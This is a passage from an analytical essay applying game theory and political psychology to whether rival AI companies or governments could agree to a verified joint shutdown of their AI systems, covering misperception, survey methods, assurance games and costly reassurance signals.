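The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that Soviet citizens had a distorted picture of Americans that closely resembled the American picture of them, which he called a mirror image. Abbe describes the same pattern between the United States and China, where each side considers itself benevolent and transparent and assumes that others can see this. Dean Acheson made the same assumption about NATO when he was confident that only an aggressor could fear it.

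People easily forget that others lack information they have themselves, as a simple laboratory task shows. Two people sit on opposite sides of a grid of objects, some of which only one of them can see. One of them, the director, tells the other which objects to move. In one study, non-Asian American students failed to take full account of the director's view in 24 per cent of trials. About 65 per cent of them moved a wrong object or had to ask for clarification at least once, while only one Chinese student did. A similar study found comparable biases among British and Taiwanese participants, so the cultural difference may depend on the task. In other research that Abbe reviews, American participants made more errors of this kind with a friend or romantic partner than with a stranger.

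An operator's private preference for a joint stop is like an object on the hidden side of the grid. The operator's managers have discussed that preference for months, and may forget that the rival has seen only a system that is still running. The finding about friends suggests that even if the heads of two AI companies know each other personally, this might not solve the problem, and could even make each more likely to assume that the other had understood. However, an experiment about moving objects is very different from a decision to switch off AI, and nobody in the experiment had a reason to doubt the director's honesty.

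### When the proposal comes from a rival

A rival may like an offer of a joint stop less because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. A draft agreement that would look fair coming from a neutral party can look suspicious coming from a competitor. A Chinese official might respond this way to an American call to slow AI development.

Some of this discounting is sensible. A competitor usually proposes terms that suit it, and may have an advantage that isn't apparent from the text, such as a second system that the agreement would leave running. Discounting becomes an error when the recipient lowers its estimate by more than the competitor's likely advantage justifies. Suppose A values a joint stop at 4 and running together at 1, as in the first example of this subject. If A suspects that B's draft has a loophole worth 1 to B at A's expense, A should value the joint stop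 at 3 and still prefer it to both running. If A values it at less than 1 just because B wrote it, A will reject an agreement that would have left it better off.

Giving a decision to a board or a cabinet instead of an individual may not prevent such mistakes. In three large group experiments, Kertzer and another team of colleagues found that groups were just as susceptible as individuals to reactive devaluation and two other biases associated with hawkish choices. There was no significant difference between groups with a leader and groups that decided as equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones.

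### Taking the other side's point of view

Many of these errors involve a failure to see how things look to the other side. Asking people to consider the other side's view is a natural remedy, but it can encourage escalation as well as restraint. In their experiment in China and the United States, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek first asked some respondents to consider how the other side saw the situation. Americans who did this became more willing to answer a de-escalation with one of their own. Chinese respondents who did this became more inclined to escalate, because they took the American step back as a sign of weakness.

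The difference makes sense if people imagine the rival as they already believe it to be. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened will imagine its fear and may want to calm it, while someone who thinks it is greedy will imagine it calculating how to gain an advantage. Other experiments fit this account. Students in China's Zhejiang province sent a partner more money after taking the partner's perspective in a cooperative game, but less in a competitive one. Perspective-taking can still help in competition, though. In a simulated arms race among Canadians, pairs in which both people took the other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains. Pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for the other person, reached fewer peaceful outcomes.

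People may also try hard and still guess wrong. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 839 people in the United States. Half rated nine kinds of possible harm to explain why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from those who were worried, and compared the results with random responses.

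Only those who agreed that the issue was dangerous guessed better than chance. The wrong guesses of those who disagreed were still closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they had made an effort. Shared politics did not explain the difference, and thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly improve accuracy. The participants were not rivals of the people they were judging, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

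The result matters for AI because operators may disagree about how dangerous their systems are. An operator that thinks the danger is exaggerated could misjudge why its competitor wants a joint stop. It may suspect a commercial motive, such as a wish to halt a stronger product, when the competitor is simply afraid.

Reminding people about the security dilemma also seems to do little. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They asked respondents to consider factors that theorists expect to reduce mistrust, including economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and how each side's actions alarm the other. None of these prompts appeared to reduce suspicion much. However, a sentence or two in a questionnaire is a weak treatment, because it can't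 give people new evidence about what the rival wants.

Real events have changed such views faster. In polls that Frank cites, about 75 per cent of Americans saw China as a hostile power in 1976, and the same percentage saw it as friendly or a close ally six years later. China still had a communist government, but the two countries had found that they could gain from working together. In Pew Research Center surveys that Abbe cites, the share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, though 71 per cent still viewed it unfavourably. These polls measure general warmth towards a country, which is only a rough guide to whether people expect it to exploit their restraint.

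### Would leaders judge better than the public?

Most of these experiments involve students or ordinary citizens, who will not decide whether to switch off an AI system. Frank thought that leaders would be quicker to suspect deceit, because they have had to deal with jealous superiors and ambitious rivals on their way up and have sometimes deceived others themselves. If he is right, experiments on the public understate how much leaders misjudge their rivals.

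Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and members of the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This makes it harder to dismiss experiments on the public, but it doesn't establish that a particular minister or chief executive would make the same mistake about a rival they know well and have staff to study.

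The conditions under which a decision is made may matter more than who makes it. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people who think quickly and intuitively favour the deterrence model, whereas those who think carefully tend to favour diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment with time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy elites and a case study of Ronald Reagan. An operator with an hour to decide whether to switch off might therefore be more likely to assume the worst about its rival than one that had considered the question months earlier.

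### How to survey AI rivals

A survey of AI rivals could use Plous's method without relying on stand-ins. Researchers would ask senior staff at two competing companies, or officials in two governments, to rate four outcomes: both sides switch off their AI, only we do, only they do, and neither does. The same people would then estimate how their counterparts would rate each outcome. To measure second-order beliefs, researchers would also ask what ratings they think their counterparts predicted for them.

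The combination of answers would matter more than any single answer. The table shows four patterns the researchers might find if they compared A's beliefs with B's own answers.

| What B's staff want | What A's staff believe | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A joint stop | B wants to run alone | A is mistaken about B. If B makes the same mistake about A, they are in a perceptual dilemma. |
| A joint stop | B wants a joint stop, but thinks A wants to run alone | A trusts B's wishes but may expect B to run out of fear. |
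| To run alone | B wants to run alone | A's mistrust is accurate, and reassurance would not help. |
| To run alone | B wants a joint stop | A is too trusting and could be exploited. |

Kertzer and colleagues have used paired surveys of this kind to study how well American foreign policy elites understand public opinion. Between 2004 and 2024, they and their predecessors surveyed 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on stereotypes. They misjudged their own compatriots despite decades of published polls, so AI executives could easily misjudge a foreign competitor whose staff nobody has polled.

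Researchers would still have to deal with respondents giving answers that make them look good. One established technique for this is the list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I would keep our system running even if our rival had switched off". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent agree with the added statement, though nobody has had to admit it individually. The method needs large samples, and few people have the authority to switch off a leading AI system, so it would suit a survey of employees better than one of chief executives.

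The researchers should also report how answers are distributed, because an average can hide the few exploiting types who, in the contagion example, were enough to make everyone run. The questions would need to specify which system would be switched off and for how long, since someone willing to slow the next model may be unwilling to shut down the one customers are using.

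## Do AI rivals prefer a joint stop to running alone?

Reassurance can lead to a joint stop only if both operators want one. If each would rather run alone, each is right to distrust the other, and better communication would only confirm that distrust. Public statements by AI companies and governments are often weaker evidence of what they want than they appear to be.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models if every other large AI company was willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). An operator in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely give the same answer, because it prefers a joint stop to both running. It would welcome an agreement that bound everyone, although it would also like to break it if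 it could.

A more revealing question would be, "If inspectors confirmed that your rival had switched off its AI system, would you keep yours running?"

| Question | Trustworthy type | Exploiting type |
|---|---|---|
| Would you rather both stop than both run? | Yes | Yes |
| Would you stop if your rival kept running? | No | No |
| Would you keep running if your rival had verifiably stopped? | No | Yes |

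Asking the third question wouldn't settle the matter, because an exploiting type has a reason to lie. But neither of the first two questions can tell the types apart, even if everyone answers honestly.

### How the risk of disaster changes the game

The exploiting type introduced earlier gets 3 from a joint stop and 5 from running alone. These payoffs don't include the chance that a running system causes a disaster that harms both operators. Suppose this operator values the disaster at −15 and thinks it is equally likely with one system running or two. If the chance is d, running alone is worth 5(1 − d) − 15d, or 5 − 20d. A joint stop avoids this risk and is worth 3, so the operator prefers it when d is above 10 per cent.

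| Chance of disaster if anyone runs | Joint stop | It runs alone | Both run | It stops alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 3 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.5 | On the boundary |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | −2.2 | −3 | Assurance game |

The operator is as ambitious in the last row as in the first, and is a trustworthy type in the last row only because it thinks running is more dangerous. Two equally ambitious operators can therefore be playing different games if they disagree about the danger.

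A moderately worried operator may prefer a joint stop to running alone and still need a great deal of reassurance that its rival will stop too. At a 12 per cent chance of disaster, this operator would stop only if it were at least 69 per cent sure that its rival would. At 20 per cent, it would need to be only 29 per cent sure.

### The Manhattan Trap

The best-known argument that the AI race is an assurance game concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions behind the view that the United States should build superintelligence before China does, but argue that these lead to the opposite conclusion. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that states are rational,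 understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

If both assumptions are true, an American project could provoke a war. China would expect to be defenceless once the project succeeded, so it would have a reason to attack American data centres first. The United States could avoid this only if China had not grasped what superintelligence meant, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman reject the first possibility because it contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. They think a project of that size would be very hard to hide. The third possibility would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

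Even without a war, the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that made it. To give a decisive advantage, the system would probably have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

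A state that kept control of its AI would still face a third danger, from within. Whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the United States might lose its own democracy even if it defeated an authoritarian rival.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence. They illustrate this with payoffs to a state of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it holds back while its rival builds. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, but the threshold is this low because they set the payoff for mutual restraint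 as high as 10.

Another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

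This example gives winning no value beyond survival, as the second assumption requires. Suppose the United States also wanted the wealth and power from a controlled superintelligence, and valued them at more than a ninth of the harm from a disaster. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, it would then build even if it were certain that China had stopped. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore holds for states that want only to survive but can fail if they also want the gains from winning, and rivals often can't tell which kind of state they face.

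### Putting a value on winning

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a writer who teaches philosophy, includes the value of winning from the start. Winning the race with a controllable AI is worth W, and losing to a rival's controllable AI is worth −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides get −D. If nobody builds, nothing happens and both get 0. With d as the chance that the winner loses control, and an equal chance of winning if both build, the payoffs are:

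- building alone: (1 − d)W − dD
- both building: −dD
- holding back alone: −(1 − d)W − dD

Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when d is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI can't be held in check the way nuclear weapons are. A country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the view Ash was criticising, building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint made sense only if the chance of disaster was well above 50 per cent. The formula gives a figure that high only for someone who thinks disaster would be at most as bad as victory would be good.

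Ash's main worry was how terrible it would be to lose, but the harm from losing does not appear in the formula, because a state deciding whether to build after its rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. The harm does affect how much trust is needed. If W is 1, D is 9, d is 20 per cent and losing is worth −1, a state would hold back if it were 44 per cent sure that its rival would. If losing were worth −5, it would have to be 71 per cent sure. Fear of defeat makes a joint stop harder to reach in an assurance game, but it doesn't turn that game into a prisoner's dilemma.

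The post applies the formula to the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is not zero, and Hassabis has said it is probably not negligible. But someone who says 10 per cent has assurance preferences only if they also think disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. That condition seems easy to meet if disaster means human extinction. However, one reader of the post pointed out that a leader might hope superintelligence would let them live almost forever, which could make winning worth far more to them personally.

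The formula also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a reply to readers, the post's writer accepts that if the loser's AI could cause one too, then at high enough levels of risk each side would hold back whatever the other did. This matters for systems already running, because each may be a separate source of danger. If each running system independently has a 12 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance with both running is about 23 per cent, and the payoff for the operator in the table above is −2.6. Stopping alone would give it −1.8, so it would switch off even if it were sure that its rival would not.

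### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues also study the development of superintelligence, but they allow one state to be ahead of the other. Their result depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and the cost of losing control. They measure this cost in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two states that are level, their formulas give these thresholds:

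| Conditions | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost above which it pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7 instead of 1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states are in an assurance game. Sharing the benefits of superintelligence would lower both thresholds, and so would doubt about whether a sprint would succeed.

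A clear lead can make a joint pause impossible even when evenly matched states with the same fear of losing control could pause together. If losing control is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, two evenly matched states in the conditions of the first row would each pause if the other did. But if one had a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the boost of 0.15 that a state gets from racing while its rival pauses, the leader would pause and the follower would race, whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The leader's reassurance would be sincere but would not help, because the follower would gain from racing even if it believed the leader.

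A pause in this model is less demanding than switching off. If both states pause, one of them still eventually reaches superintelligence safely, so each keeps a chance of winning. The thresholds could be much higher for switching off systems that already earn money.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes as evidence that governments and the public increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. But *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary of their work from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. If so, those powers may be below the first threshold, where neither would pause even if it trusted the other. Root's result is also conditional, because cooperation becomes possible in his model only after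 he adds accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control.

### Why an operator might keep running alone

An operator can be worried about its AI and still have good reasons, most obviously money, to run it after a rival has stopped. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Acceleration makes a country more likely to be first but imposes a risk on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared harm from that risk. If the gain is smaller, mutual restraint can be stable.

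They then add the income that each country earns while waiting for AGI. Suppose accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 2 when AGI arrives but a shared loss of 3, so that restraint is better by 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, that advantage counts in only a tenth of rounds, while any extra income from accelerating counts in the other nine tenths. Extra income of just over 0.11 a round is enough to make a country accelerate even if its rival holds back. An AI company that ran alone could similarly gain its rival's customers every month, while the disaster it feared might be years away.

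Abraham and colleagues find one way to offset this temptation. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, both may hold back, provided that AGI is probably far off and that both do better in the meantime by holding back than by accelerating together. The second condition is plausible when rivals are deciding how fast to develop AI, but it is much harder to meet when they are deciding whether to switch it off. Two companies that both keep their systems on will usually earn more each month than two that have both switched off, so resuming may not be much of a punishment.

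Customers would also lose something if AI were switched off. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which covers a survey of American voters, includes an argument from opponents of regulation that AI lets small businesses operate on a scale once reserved for large firms. An operator could therefore believe it was serving the public by keeping its AI running after its rival had stopped.

An operator may also think the danger is small. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. An operator whose system has run for a year without serious trouble has some reason to think another year will be safe, even if its competitors disagree. In the table above, lowering the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 per cent makes running alone the operator's first choice.

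More troublingly, an operator might expect to be safer once its rival had stopped. Much of the case against racing, as Katzke and Futerman themselves argue, is that competitors hurry and neglect safety. But if hurry is the main danger, a sole operator could slow down and take precautions. Suppose the operator in the table thinks the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if both run but only 5 per cent if it runs alone. Running alone is then worth 4, against 3 for a joint stop, so the operator would keep running. Its reason to switch off after its rival stops is weaker when more of the danger comes from competition. An argument for a joint stop is stronger if it rests on dangers that would remain without a race, such as a system that nobody knows how to control, however slowly they proceed.

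A joint stop could leave a country as a whole better off but not its leaders. Katzke and Futerman's third danger, the concentration of power, would threaten most citizens but could attract the few who expected to hold it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single actor, although a governing party in the United States also has elections to win. Its leaders may prefer economic growth before the next election to protection from a disaster that might come afterward.

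The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that an agreement would last even if both governments took safety seriously. In a 2024 passage quoted in the LessWrong post, he argues that such governments would also understand how much power was at stake, so each would be tempted to break the agreement and race to superintelligence, and would fear that the other was about to do the same.

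Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives what looks like the strongest objection. He models two sides deciding when to deploy AGI in a race that is already under way. A disaster would harm both sides, whichever caused it, so the harm appears in the payoffs from both deploying and waiting, and cancels out. Similarly, if its rival is running, the operator in the table does better by 1 − d if it runs too, whether disaster is worth −15 or −15,000. Tan concludes that a greater potential disaster does not deter the race, and that it widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

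Tan's model explains well why fear alone won't stop a race, but it doesn't show that rivals would reject a joint stop. Tan contrasts his model, which takes the rival's acceleration as given, with that of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before the race begins. His result therefore answers the second question in the first table, to which trustworthy and exploiting types both say no. After a rival's verified stop, the disaster can happen only if the remaining operator runs, so it no longer cancels out when that operator compares running with stopping.

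### What companies, governments and the public have said

Company leaders have mostly called for restraint that would bind everyone. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would examine new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading AI companies could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reports. The rules would cover the most advanced models from every country, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The proposal is more specific than his answer at Davos, but it concerns new models and the pace of research, and leaves open whether Google would keep its existing models on if its competitors switched theirs off.

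The American government has sounded more like an exploiting type. The opening of its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance", as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. These documents show that the government wants to win a race it believes is happening, but not what it would do if China verifiably stopped. A trustworthy government might also try to win if it expected China to keep going.

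Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A reader who commented on *The Selfish Moratorium* made a similar point, citing Chinese policy documents that emphasise cheap, widely used models and industrial robots. A government with those priorities might readily agree not to build superintelligence, because it would give up little it wanted. But if its factories relied on existing models, it might still prefer both countries' models running to both being switched off, a preference known in game theory as deadlock.

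Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction. They expect attempts to control AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both sectors will depend on AI. They are hopeful about controlling superintelligence, partly because nobody has built it into an economy yet. Their argument for an assurance game therefore does little to support the idea that governments would want to switch off systems already in wide use.

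Americans seem more cautious than their government. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe. In an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71 per cent thought AI development was moving too fast. Neither result shows what people would want if a rival stopped first.

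Polls that mention competition give a more mixed picture. RAND found that most Americans regarded their country's leadership in AI as crucial. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found less enthusiasm among American adults surveyed in late June 2026. Forty-three per cent called US leadership extremely or very important, and most thought China was already more advanced. Wanting to lead is compatible with either game, since a person might want the United States to win if there is a race but prefer that there be none.

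The most informative result comes from Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. When forced to choose in April 2026, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if the country might lose its lead as a result. They accepted restraint without any promise that China would do the same, so they would probably also accept it if China had already stopped. But the question was about rules, and voters might answer differently if they had to give up an AI system they used at work.

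People's behaviour under competition may also differ from what they tell pollsters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, although the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it.

A rival trying to judge American intentions would have to decide whose preferences count. Companies and governments can switch off a commercial AI system, but voters can't. In June 2026 an American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, Axios reports, and OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to partners vetted by the government, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Neither company was responding to a rival's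 offer to stop, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they prefer a joint stop to running alone. But it shows that a government can take a deployed model out of service against its owner's wishes. A foreign rival would therefore need to know what both the American government and the companies want.

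## What makes a signal of restraint believable?

Baliga and Sjöström showed that cheap talk can sometimes prevent a race, but players who would exploit a rival's restraint never reveal themselves through it. A costly signal can expose them because they would be unwilling to copy it. The theory of costly signals comes from work on states, arms and diplomatic crises, not on running AI systems, but we can still use it to work out how large an initial shutdown would have to be before a doubtful rival should believe it.

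### A first step with part of the stakes

Kydd's 2000 reassurance model has two rounds. In the first, both sides simultaneously choose whether to cooperate, with only part of the total at stake. Each then sees what the other did, revises its opinion, and chooses again with the rest at stake. A side that doubts its rival too much to risk everything at once may still be willing to risk a part.

Kydd's central condition is that trustworthy sides must be more willing than exploiting ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. According to Yoder and Haynes, this can hold because both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only an exploiting type gives up a gain by cooperating with a cooperative rival.

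Suppose A and B have the same payoffs as before. A trustworthy operator gets 4 from a joint stop, 3 from running alone, 1 if both run and 0 if it stops alone. An exploiting operator gets 3, 5, 1 and 0 in the same cases. Let t be each operator's estimate of the chance that the other is trustworthy, and let s be the share of the stakes in round one.

Suppose trustworthy operators stop in round one and exploiting ones run. If neither type would gain by switching to the other's move, this is a separating equilibrium, and each operator's move reveals its type. In round two, both operators stop again if both stopped in round one, and otherwise both run. The table gives an operator's total payoff over both rounds.

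| Operator's type and first move | If the rival is trustworthy | If the rival is exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, stops | 4s + 4(1 − s) = 4 | 0 + (1 − s) = 1 − s |
| Trustworthy, runs | 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s | 1 |
| Exploiting, stops, then runs | 3s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 2s | 0 + (1 − s) = 1 − s |
| Exploiting, runs | 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s | 1 |

For a trustworthy operator, stopping instead of running gains 4 − (1 + 2s), or 3 − 2s, if the rival is trustworthy, and loses s if the rival is exploiting. It dares to stop if t(3 − 2s) is at least (1 − t)s. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in s gives the upper limit:

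- s ≤ 3t/(1 + t)

An exploiting operator that imitates a trustworthy one gains (5 − 2s) − (1 + 4s), or 4 − 6s, if the rival is trustworthy, and also loses s if the rival is exploiting. It declines to imitate if t(4 − 6s) is no more than (1 − t)s, which gives the lower limit:

- s ≥ 4t/(1 + 5t)

Suppose t is 0.3. If A and B decided everything in a single round, a trustworthy operator would keep its AI running, because with these payoffs it stops only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop. With two rounds, a first step of 48 to 69 per cent of the stakes separates trustworthy operators from untrustworthy ones. If the stakes were spread evenly over a year, A and B would first switch off for 25 to 36 weeks, then decide about the rest of the year.

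A trustworthy operator does best with the shortest step in this range, because that minimises its loss if the rival exploits it. At 48 per cent, its expected payoff is about 1.56, compared with 1 if both run throughout.

If t is accurate, joint stops will still be rare. Both operators are trustworthy in only 9 per cent of pairs, and in another 42 per cent a trustworthy operator stops in round one while an exploiting one runs. In a perceptual dilemma, however, both operators are trustworthy and t is too low. If they both play this equilibrium, the first step succeeds and they then both stop with everything at stake.

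### How much room there is

Both limits depend on how much the operators trust each other at the start.

| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | Smallest step that exploiting types won't imitate | Largest step that trustworthy types will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 48% | 69% |
| 40% | 53% | 86% |
| 50% | 57% | 100% |

The smallest revealing step grows as trust rises, because an exploiting operator imitates in the hope of cheating a trustworthy rival in round two, and it is more likely to meet one when trustworthy rivals are common. When t is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, the smallest revealing step equals the largest step a trustworthy operator would risk. Below that, an exploiting operator would copy any step a trustworthy operator would risk.

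Kydd was more optimistic in a 2005 book, which Yoder and Haynes quote as saying that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Very suspicious sides just need to start with smaller stakes. This holds for the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use, where successful exploitation gives an exploiter the same gain over mutual conflict that mutual cooperation gives a trustworthy side. But in the illustration, the exploiting operator can gain 4 (from 1 to 5), while the trustworthy one can gain only 3 (from 1 to 4).

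This difference matters most when t is very low. Both types are then likely to lose s and only occasionally win the prize in round two, so the type with the larger prize will risk more. If running alone were worth 4 to the exploiting type instead of 5, the lower limit would be 3t/(1 + 3t). That is always below 3t/(1 + t), so reassurance could start from any level of trust above zero. Whether Kydd's condition holds therefore depends on how profitable exploitation is. An operator that expected to take over a whole market as soon as its rival switched off might be more willing to gamble than a trustworthy one.

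The table partly supports the offensive realists, who think that a step safe enough for a frightened state is nearly always safe enough for a hostile one to imitate. Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem". When t is 10 per cent, the first step must fall within a range less than one percentage point wide, and nobody can measure what is at stake in switching off AI that precisely. At 30 per cent the range is 21 points wide, so A and B could misjudge the stakes considerably and still choose a step that worked.

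The operators might never take even a step of the right size, because a second equilibrium exists in which both keep running in both rounds. If A expects B to run whatever B's type, A can only lose by stopping, and the same is true for B. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside, and so do Yoder and Haynes. They think it unrealistic that sides with enough trust would settle for conflict when a better outcome was available. But two AI operators that have never discussed a joint stop might well end up in this equilibrium, since neither would have reason to expect the other to stop first or to notice an opening.

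### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out an older plan for starting the process, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He had explained his reasoning to a Harvard audience the year before, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). In the arms race, the great powers answered each other's build-ups with build-ups of their own, so Osgood thought they might also answer restraint with restraint.

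Under GRIT, one side makes a concession without waiting for an agreement. It announces the concession in advance, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate, though not necessarily in the same form. It then keeps making concessions for a long time, even if the other side doesn't respond right away or tension rises elsewhere. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* adds that the concessions grow if the other side reciprocates. According to Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, the steps should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side that takes them, but large enough to matter.

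In the two-round example, a first step small enough to be safe is also easy to imitate. Suppose t is 0.3 and the first step is 20 per cent of the stakes. If trustworthy operators treated a first stop as proof of trustworthiness, an exploiting operator would stop first and then run, because it would expect 1.94 from doing so and only 1.24 from running at once.

If every exploiting operator did this, a stop would reveal nothing and trust would stay at 30 per cent. That is too low for a trustworthy operator to stop in round two, so exploiting operators would no longer gain from imitating. Yoder and Haynes call the result a mixed equilibrium, in which some exploiting types imitate and trustworthy types respond to a first stop only some of the time. In this example, a first stop would raise trust to the necessary one half only if no more than about 43 per cent of exploiting operators imitated.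 Small steps would still change opinions, but by less than Osgood may have hoped.

GRIT also differs from Kydd's model in that one side moves first. If B is certain to keep running during A's first step, A's payoff on that share of the stakes falls from 1 to 0 whether A is trustworthy or exploiting. An exploiting A gives up no more than a trustworthy one, because it can't exploit B while B keeps running. In the two-round example, the two types could be told apart because B might stop too.

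This suggests one reason to announce a step in advance. Suppose A names the date on which it will switch off and invites B to do the same. If A intends to exploit B, keeping its word may mean giving up a chance to run alone. A date also makes it easier for two trustworthy operators to escape the equilibrium in which each runs because it expects the other to.

### What publicity and repetition add

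Mistakes about public steps are also easier to correct. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's analysis, rivals eventually cooperate if both know about a misperception, but can stay trapped in conflict if only one does. Suppose B has switched off its system, but A is using a faulty monitor that shows it still running. If B can see the false reading, it can explain the error or invite an inspection. Otherwise, A will switch its own system back on for no reason that B can detect, and B may conclude that A was never sincere.

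Publicity can also make failure harder to reverse. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models successive generations of decision-makers who can send costly peaceful messages, which exploiting types sometimes imitate, as in Kydd's model. If private messages have even a small chance of leaking, they become a public reputation that later generations inherit, and the relationship can settle permanently into peace or conflict. If an operator's first attempt at restraint fails in public, its successors may therefore have to overcome that failure too.

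Repetition helps by spreading what an imitator could gain from cheating over several rounds. In the two-round example, an exploiting operator that got through round one could cheat on everything that remained. Suppose instead that A and B split the remainder, with two thirds in round two and one third in round three, and that if either runs, both run permanently from then on. An imitator can now cheat in round two and lose any chance to gain more in round three, or behave until round three and cheat on the smaller part.

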